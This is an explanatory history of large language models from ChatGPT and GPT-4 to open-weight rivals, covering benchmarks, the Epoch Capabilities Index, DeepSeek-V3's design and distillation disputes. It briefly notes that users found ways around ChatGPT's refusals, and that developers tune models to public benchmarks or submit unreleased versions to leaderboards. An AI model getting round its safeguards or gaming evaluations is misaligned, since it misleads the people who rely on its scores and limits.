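ChatGPT's makers mostly played down the simplest explanation, that it was a better model. Schulman said it did not differ substantially from its predecessors on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make OpenAI's models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

However, those earlier models differed from ChatGPT. According to the data company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained the older GPT-3.5 model, davinci-002, on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, and used full RLHF only for its successor, davinci-003. Davinci-003 came out at about the same time as ChatGPT. Fedus also said that the new conversational data had a big positive effect. Developers had therefore had models with similar knowledge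 and reasoning for months, but probably not one as good at working out what people wanted.

The conversational form made that knowledge easier to reach. GPT-3 users often had to design a prompt that led the model to the right continuation, whereas ChatGPT users could ask for what they wanted and then ask for changes. Leike thought people were responding to this ease of use as well as to the model's attempts to be helpful. But conversation alone can't explain the success, because Meena, LaMDA and BlenderBot were conversational too. Google had judged Meena by whether it sounded like a sensible person. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on requests from paying customers, so it could do tasks as well as talk about them. Only 8.4% of the requests in InstructGPT's ranking data were for chat.

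Because ChatGPT was free, millions of people could find this out for themselves. Most earlier users of OpenAI's API had come from a waiting list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, later said he had expected another company to build a chatbot on the API and was puzzled that nobody had done it well. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's rules had long forbidden many of the chatbots developers wanted to make. But BlenderBot and Galactica were also free to try, so free access probably helped ChatGPT spread only because people liked it.

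ChatGPT's refusals made a public release easier to tolerate. Agarwal said training on human preferences had taught the model to decline many requests. The contractors also liked replies that made clear a machine had written them. This helped ChatGPT avoid the kind of dispute that LaMDA had caused earlier in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded from its answers that it was sentient. Still, refusals were probably not decisive in the launch. OpenAI judged the risk acceptable largely because GPT-3.5 was already public and ChatGPT seemed somewhat safer and more factual in limited tests. Users soon found ways around the refusals, and OpenAI added the tricks that worked to its training data.

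Timing helped in two ways. A base model as capable as GPT-3.5 had existed for less than a year, so nobody could have built ChatGPT in Meena's time. OpenAI's most capable rivals, Google and Anthropic, had the means to build something similar but chose to delay releasing their models, so OpenAI had little competition when it released a free assistant.

These explanations are hard to separate, because OpenAI changed the training data, the interface and the price at the same time. Neither free access nor a capable model was enough by itself, since BlenderBot was free but failed to attract people, and the GPT-3.5 models on the API were capable but remained little known outside the industry. Most plausibly, ChatGPT succeeded because people found it useful when they first tried it and could easily show it to others. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots of conversations in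 the days after the launch. But Leike said "We don't know" when asked in March 2023 what had made ChatGPT spread so fast.

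## What did GPT-4 add, and how long did rivals take to match it?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It did far better than GPT-3.5 on exams and benchmarks, and it could take images as input. OpenAI had also forecast part of its performance from much smaller models. For almost a year, no rival scored higher on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. After that, the lead changed every few weeks, although OpenAI held it most of the time.

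### What OpenAI disclosed and what it predicted

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 only in outline, as a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding further details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers had given most of these details. Epoch AI estimates that training used about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but without the missing details, outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4's improvement came from additional compute and how much from better data or methods.

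The main technical claim was about prediction. Developers can try out many settings on a small model, but they can't afford to do so on a run as large as GPT-4's. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave predictably as models grow, and tested them by forecasting GPT-4's final loss from smaller runs with the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

$C$ is the training compute and $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, like $E$ in Chinchilla's formula. The smaller models used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using its partial results, and the forecast was highly accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data.

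OpenAI did not publish the constants, but Chinchilla's formula gives an idea of how large a drop in loss the forecast had to cover. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calculates that under that formula the removable part of the loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.154}$, so multiplying compute by 10,000 would cut it to about a quarter.

A loss on computer code doesn't tell a developer whether the model can write a working program. OpenAI's second forecast was for HumanEval, its set of Python problems, and used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute:

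$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log \text{pass rate}(C)\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side averages the logarithm of the pass rate over a set of problems $P$. A value of 2.3 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%, and a value of 0.7 to one of 50%. The logarithm captures the difference when a small model may solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a larger one once in 1,000. An ordinary score would show both as zero, which is one reason "emergent abilities" can seem to appear suddenly. But the method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for four others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than expected.

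Some abilities did not follow a smooth trend. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of its outcome. Researchers had collected this task and several others because larger models did worse on them. GPT-4 reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect, although anyone extrapolating from smaller models would have expected it to fail. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average error and its success at a kind of task that smaller models sometimes managed, but it could not have used those forecasts to list what GPT-4 would be able to do.

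### The exam results

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. These are some of the results from March 2023, with OpenAI's estimates of the percentile among human test-takers:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (about 10th) | 298 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
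| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining, because the base model did as well on multiple-choice questions as the model trained with RLHF. Some exam questions had been in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

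The bar exam result received the most publicity and later the most criticism. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for the 90th percentile and that the exam's administrators publish no percentiles. The figure matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Martínez's own estimates depend on the comparison group:

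| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group on the whole exam.) The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* Martínez's argument about February candidates is still convincing, but it concerns only the percentile. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score and questioned how the original team graded its essays. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5 under any of these comparisons.

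### Images and speech

Training a language model on images is a different kind of change from making it larger. The model operates on vectors, so an image first has to become a sequence of them. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, did this by cutting the image into squares. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list $x_i$ of 768 numbers, and a learned matrix $W$ turns it into a vector:

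$$z_i = W x_i + p_i$$

The vector $p_i$ encodes the position of the patch. A transformer can then process patches much as it processes tokens, so the vector for a patch showing part of a wheel can incorporate information from the rest of the car. A network that processes images this way is called a vision encoder. Its output vectors must also represent content in a form the language model can use, and developers have achieved this in different ways.

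It takes less compute to attach a vision encoder to an existing language model. DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) did this with Chinchilla, keeping the parameters of both the encoder and Chinchilla fixed. A small network condensed each image into 64 vectors, and new layers between Chinchilla's existing ones let text tokens attend to those vectors. A learned gate on each new layer started at zero, so the combined model initially behaved exactly like Chinchilla, and image information entered gradually during training. With 32 examples in the prompt, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 image and video tasks.

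Google instead trained Gemini 1.0, announced in December 2023, on text, images, audio and video together from the start, so all its parameters could adapt to every kind of input. This approach is more expensive, because a developer can't reuse a finished language model, and the different kinds of data compete for the same parameters. OpenAI did not disclose which approach it used for GPT-4. It also held back image input at first, and ChatGPT users received it only in September 2023.

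The benefits of joint training are clearest in speech. ChatGPT's first voice mode used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The transcript left out tone of voice, background sounds and overlapping speakers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as a single network end to end on text, images and audio. It reported that the average delay before a spoken reply fell from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to 0.32 seconds with GPT-4o, and that the new model could also laugh or sing.

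There is little evidence that images or audio made these models better at text. OpenAI listed GPT-4's exam scores with and without vision. They were identical on 25 of 34 exams, higher with vision on seven and lower on two. The clearest gain was on the GRE's quantitative section, which contains charts. GPT-4 rose from about the 62nd to the 80th percentile there. But it also gained four points on the verbal section, which has no pictures, and lost six on a mathematics contest, so some of the differences are probably noise. OpenAI said that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, its text-and-image predecessor, on English text and code, which suggests that adding speech did not make the model worse at either.

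The best evidence that multimodal training helps comes from controlled experiments. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250 training runs on seven kinds of data. Different kinds of data could help or hinder one another, depending on model size and the amount of data. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text predicted both better than models trained on only one. The improvement was in loss, and no laboratory has published a comparison at GPT-4's scale. Multimodal training clearly widened what people could use the models for, but it probably explains little of the period's progress on text.

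### The rivals of 2023 and early 2024

Google's PaLM 2 (May 2023) and Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023) each scored about 78% on MMLU, well below GPT-4. But Claude 2 could read 100,000 tokens at once, compared with 32,768 for the longer-context version of GPT-4.

Google claimed to have overtaken GPT-4 in December 2023 with Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini 1.0 model. It advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, but Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought per question and usually gave the most common answer, while GPT-4 answered directly after five worked examples. Google's technical report also compared the models using the same methods, and Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 chains of thought but trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% with five examples. The public could not use the model until February 2024.

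A week after that, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that could read up to a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3. That is enough for about an hour of video or several long novels. In Google's tests, it almost always found a sentence hidden in a text of this length. Given a grammar book in its prompt, it also learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Few benchmarks at the time measured this ability.

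Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. It scored 86.8% on MMLU, only 0.4 points above GPT-4, but its lead on programming problems was much larger. Judging whether it was the better model overall requires a way to combine the results of many tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor at tracking several years of progress, because early models score near zero on hard ones and later models score near 100% on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

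$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that also appears in reward models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took both an old and a new benchmark link the two, much as a chess player who has faced two others makes it possible to compare them. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

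The largest simplification is to describe a model with one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Gemini models showed the reverse on the image test. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Epoch AI gives these scores for GPT-4 and its early competitors:

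| Model | Released | Index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| Claude 2 | Jul 2023 | 119.4 | 115.7–125.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Dec 2023 | 116.7 | 113.9–121.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 version | 127.1 | 124.3–131.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 125.9–132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 127.3–137.5 |

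By this measure, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in its version name. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held the top position in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

### Closer competition or more frequent releases?

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition. But a company that releases a slightly better model every two months also produces short leads, even if no rival is near. In Epoch's table, seven of the 17 changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. Two more happened on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day. Counting by company instead of by model, and giving that day to the higher-scoring OpenAI model, the record looks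 like this:

| Leading company | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mar 2023 – Feb 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Feb – Apr 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Apr – Jun 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Jun – Sep 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | Sep 2024 – Mar 2025 | 194 |
| Google | Mar – Apr 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | Apr – Nov 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Nov – Dec 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | Dec 2025 – end of Jun 2026 | 201 |

OpenAI led for about 80% of the time after GPT-4 lost first place, and three of its leads lasted more than six months. Much of the apparent turnover in first place came from how often OpenAI released models.

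Many of the changes of leader were also too small to be certain. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher by any amount. Claude 3 Opus was one point above GPT-4, well within the uncertainty of both scores. The first later leader whose whole confidence interval is above GPT-4's is o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, so by a strict standard it could be said that GPT-4 was not clearly beaten for eighteen months. Recalculating the index can also reverse the order of two models. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, but Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0.

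The gaps between companies are a better test of convergence than the number of changes. Claude 2 scored 6.5 points below GPT-4 in July 2023, but Claude Fable 5 was level with the best OpenAI model in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 6.2 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. However, a gap of a given size now represents less time than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Claude 2's gap equalled about ten months of progress at the earlier rate, and Gemini's about five months at the later one.

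So the leading companies converged, though less than 17 changes of leader suggest, and only American companies converged at the very top. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months.

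## How did open-weight models stay close to the frontier?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of three to four months on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and mid-2026. Estimates from other tests are as high as ten months. Developers of open models kept up mainly by building on published methods and using their compute more efficiently. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused some of them of training on the outputs of closed models, but any effect is hard to measure.

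### From LLaMA to Qwen2.5

Meta released LLaMA, a set of dense models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. Meta wanted models that needed little compute to run, so it trained the smaller ones well past Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, and the largest version was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM. Meta reached that level using only publicly available data.

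The table shows how the main open models of the next two years divided their compute, estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Feb 2023 | 13B | 1.0T | 77 | $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70B | 2.0T | 29 | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
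| Qwen2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 72B | 18T | 250 | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37B | 14.8T | 400 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

*ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes that Meta licensed LLaMA for research only. Someone leaked the parameters online within about a week. Llama 2 was the first version that most companies could legally build products on, but it was still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI gives the largest Llama 2 model 113 points, against 126 for GPT-4, which used an estimated 26 times as much compute.

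In September 2023 the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B, which scores 111 on the same index, almost as high as a Llama 2 model ten times its size. Mistral did not disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell how it achieved this. In December it released Mixtral, which made mixture-of-experts designs popular among open developers.

Meta then caught up with GPT-4 largely by using more training compute for Llama 3.1 405B than Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. Even so, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

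The Chinese company Alibaba got similar results from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 72B. In DeepSeek's tests of base models, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on competition mathematics, 54.4% to 49.0%, with a fifth of the compute. It did much worse on TriviaQA's factual questions, 71.9% to 82.7%, as one would expect of a small model trained on a lot of text, since it has fewer parameters in which to store facts.

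### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains its design in unusual detail.

One part of the design saves memory when the model is in use. While a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, and each uses a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. A learned matrix shrinks the token's vector $h_t$ to a vector $c_t$ of 512 numbers, from which two other matrices produce the keys and values of all the heads:

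$$c_t = W^{D} h_t \qquad k_t = W^{UK} c_t \qquad v_t = W^{UV} c_t$$

For each token, the model stores only $c_t$ and 64 numbers that encode the token's position, or 576 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this takes about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. The advantage over rival models was smaller. In Llama 3.1, for example, groups of heads share keys and values, which reduces storage to 2,048 numbers per token in each layer.

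DeepSeek also found a better way to spread work among experts. In most layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The usual penalty for overusing a few experts (an "auxiliary loss") keeps all the processors busy, but it can make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias $b_i$ and had the router pick the eight experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the router's score for that expert. After each training step, the program lowered the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by the same amount for underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights on their outputs still come from $s_i$. DeepSeek kept a tiny penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

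DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in training with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so the data has to be rescaled to fit that range, and a single very large number can ruin the precision of everything scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the data in groups of 128 numbers and the parameters in blocks of 128 × 128, so that a very large number affects only its own group or block. It also added up the products at higher precision and kept sensitive parts, such as attention and the router, at 16 or 32 bits. In two test models trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

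DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict two tokens at each position, which gave it more to learn from each text. A small additional module predicted the token after the next one. Its loss was weighted at 0.3 relative to the ordinary loss for the first 10 trillion tokens and at 0.1 after that. Users can discard the module or use it to predict tokens ahead, which speeds up text generation.

DeepSeek tested two of these changes separately on models with about 229 billion parameters. Balancing without the penalty raised the score on HumanEval, the set of Python problems, from 40.2% to 46.3%, and predicting an extra token raised it from 44.5% to 53.7%. Scores on competition mathematics rose by one to two points, while scores on MMLU, the academic exam questions, fell by about one point. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the size of these gains is uncertain, but scores on most other tests improved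 too.

The usual rule gives the training compute:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two base models, DeepSeek-V3 led by 61.6% to 49.0% on competition mathematics and by 87.1% to 84.4% on MMLU. Its training data contributed to these results along with its efficient design. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in the data, and its lead was largest in those areas. Llama was slightly better at predicting general text and clearly better on school reading exams.

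### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million processor hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can read, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor hour, the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million.

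The hours are plausible, since dividing the pretraining compute by them gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each processor, roughly a third of what an H800 can do with 16-bit numbers. But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek said that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design and the data. It also counts the processors at a rental price rather than what they cost to buy, and includes no salaries. It can therefore be compared with the cost of another model's final run, but not with a laboratory's budget.

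### The open models of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on V3, only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Meta lost its position among open developers that spring. It had advertised Llama 4's high rank on a website where users vote on anonymous answers, but the version it submitted was an experimental one that it did not release. The public version ranked far lower. In April 2026 Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

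Chinese companies took over the lead in open models, with one notable American entry from OpenAI. These are scores from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, next to a closed model released in the same month:

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) | 140.8 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 145.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
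| Z.ai's GLM-5 (Feb 2026) | 146.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (Apr 2026) | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026, seemed to close much of this gap. The state news agency Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the model came third on the intelligence index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both in a test of building web pages. Moonshot also had a practical reason to give the parameters away. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) explains that demand had forced the company to stop taking new subscribers within three days, and that other companies could now run the model on their own computers.

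Moonshot released the parameters of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. By late November it was the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 points, but Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, so these scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

### Measuring the lag

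Epoch AI measures how many months open models lag behind the frontier. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date when that model would not have been significantly worse than the leader. The open model counts as not significantly worse if it beats the leader from that date in at least 5% of recalculations of the index from resampled test results. Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026.

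This test is lenient. If the open model's estimated score must exceed the old leader's, the 2026 lag grows to six months. The average gap in that period was 8 points, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the gap also implies a lag of roughly six months.

Government evaluators have found similar or longer lags. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems, and the best open model in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. The American equivalent, the Center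 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a broader range of abilities and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

AISI warned that its result did not show how quickly open models would match closed models' large gains in hacking ability in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not match those gains, and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index.

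### Why the lag stayed short

Published research saved open developers much trial and error. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek combined its own ideas with published ones, including a proposal from Meta researchers for multi-token prediction. Moonshot then based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. Closed developers also revealed which directions were worth pursuing simply by releasing products, as OpenAI did with o1.

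Better methods let open developers build more capable models with less compute. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 22 points above GPT-4 with about a quarter of its estimated compute. It comes within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of that model's compute, though Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Closed laboratories were becoming more efficient too, so these comparisons show that catching up had come to require little compute, but not that the open developers' methods were better.

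Training on more data per parameter can't explain how open-model developers with less compute stayed close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, and by 2025 recent models had reached 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Small models trained for longer are cheap to run, which helped open models spread, but they aren't the best models that a given training budget can produce. The ratio looks extreme partly because it ignores inactive parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall.

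The most disputed explanation is distillation, here meaning training on the outputs of someone else's model. Researchers did this openly at first. In March 2023 a Stanford team taught the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had broken this rule. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

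In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek replied to the earlier accusation. It said the web pages in V3's pretraining data included text written by OpenAI's models, but it had not added this text deliberately. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation can't have replaced pretraining. At 10,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would have supplied 160 billion tokens, or about 1% of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Post-training needs far less data, so distillation could have made a large difference there. For example, DeepSeek notably improved V3's reasoning by training it on reasoning examples from one of its own R1 models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called that model "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the frontier in post-training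 than in pretraining, which is consistent with distillation helping mainly in post-training.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026 and that Chinese models' lag may now grow to nine months. But the United States also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced processors abroad, so a longer lag would not show which restriction had caused it.

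### The gap in use

Benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, and an index can't include a model that nobody outside the lab has tested. Models are also tested at different effort levels. According to thezvi, all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests.

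A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by then.

Tests based on real work show wider gaps. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave models tasks from fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of them, compared with 5.4% for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 2.7% for GLM 5.3, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again. It cited a financial research benchmark on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. CafeF cautions that most of the scores for that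 month's new Chinese models came from the companies themselves.

Open models have nevertheless become much more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Open models can also be far cheaper for the tasks they can do. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

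## Why did the largest pretraining runs of 2024 and 2025 disappoint?

In 2024 and 2025 several companies trained models with more compute than GPT-4, and most fell short of expectations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best-documented case, probably improved about as much as scaling laws predict for ten times the compute, but that improvement is modest. Reasoning models meanwhile offered larger gains in mathematics and programming for much less money. Meta's largest model seems to have failed mainly because of mistakes in its training, so its failure is weak evidence about scaling.

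### From Orion to Grok 4

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI employees had seen only limited gains from Orion, the company's next large model. According to TechCrunch's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), Orion outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had outperformed GPT-3, and it might not be reliably better at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. Bloomberg, quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, added that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns.

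OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reports that it used more compute and data than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA, %) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
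| Graduate-level science (GPQA, %) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024, %) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
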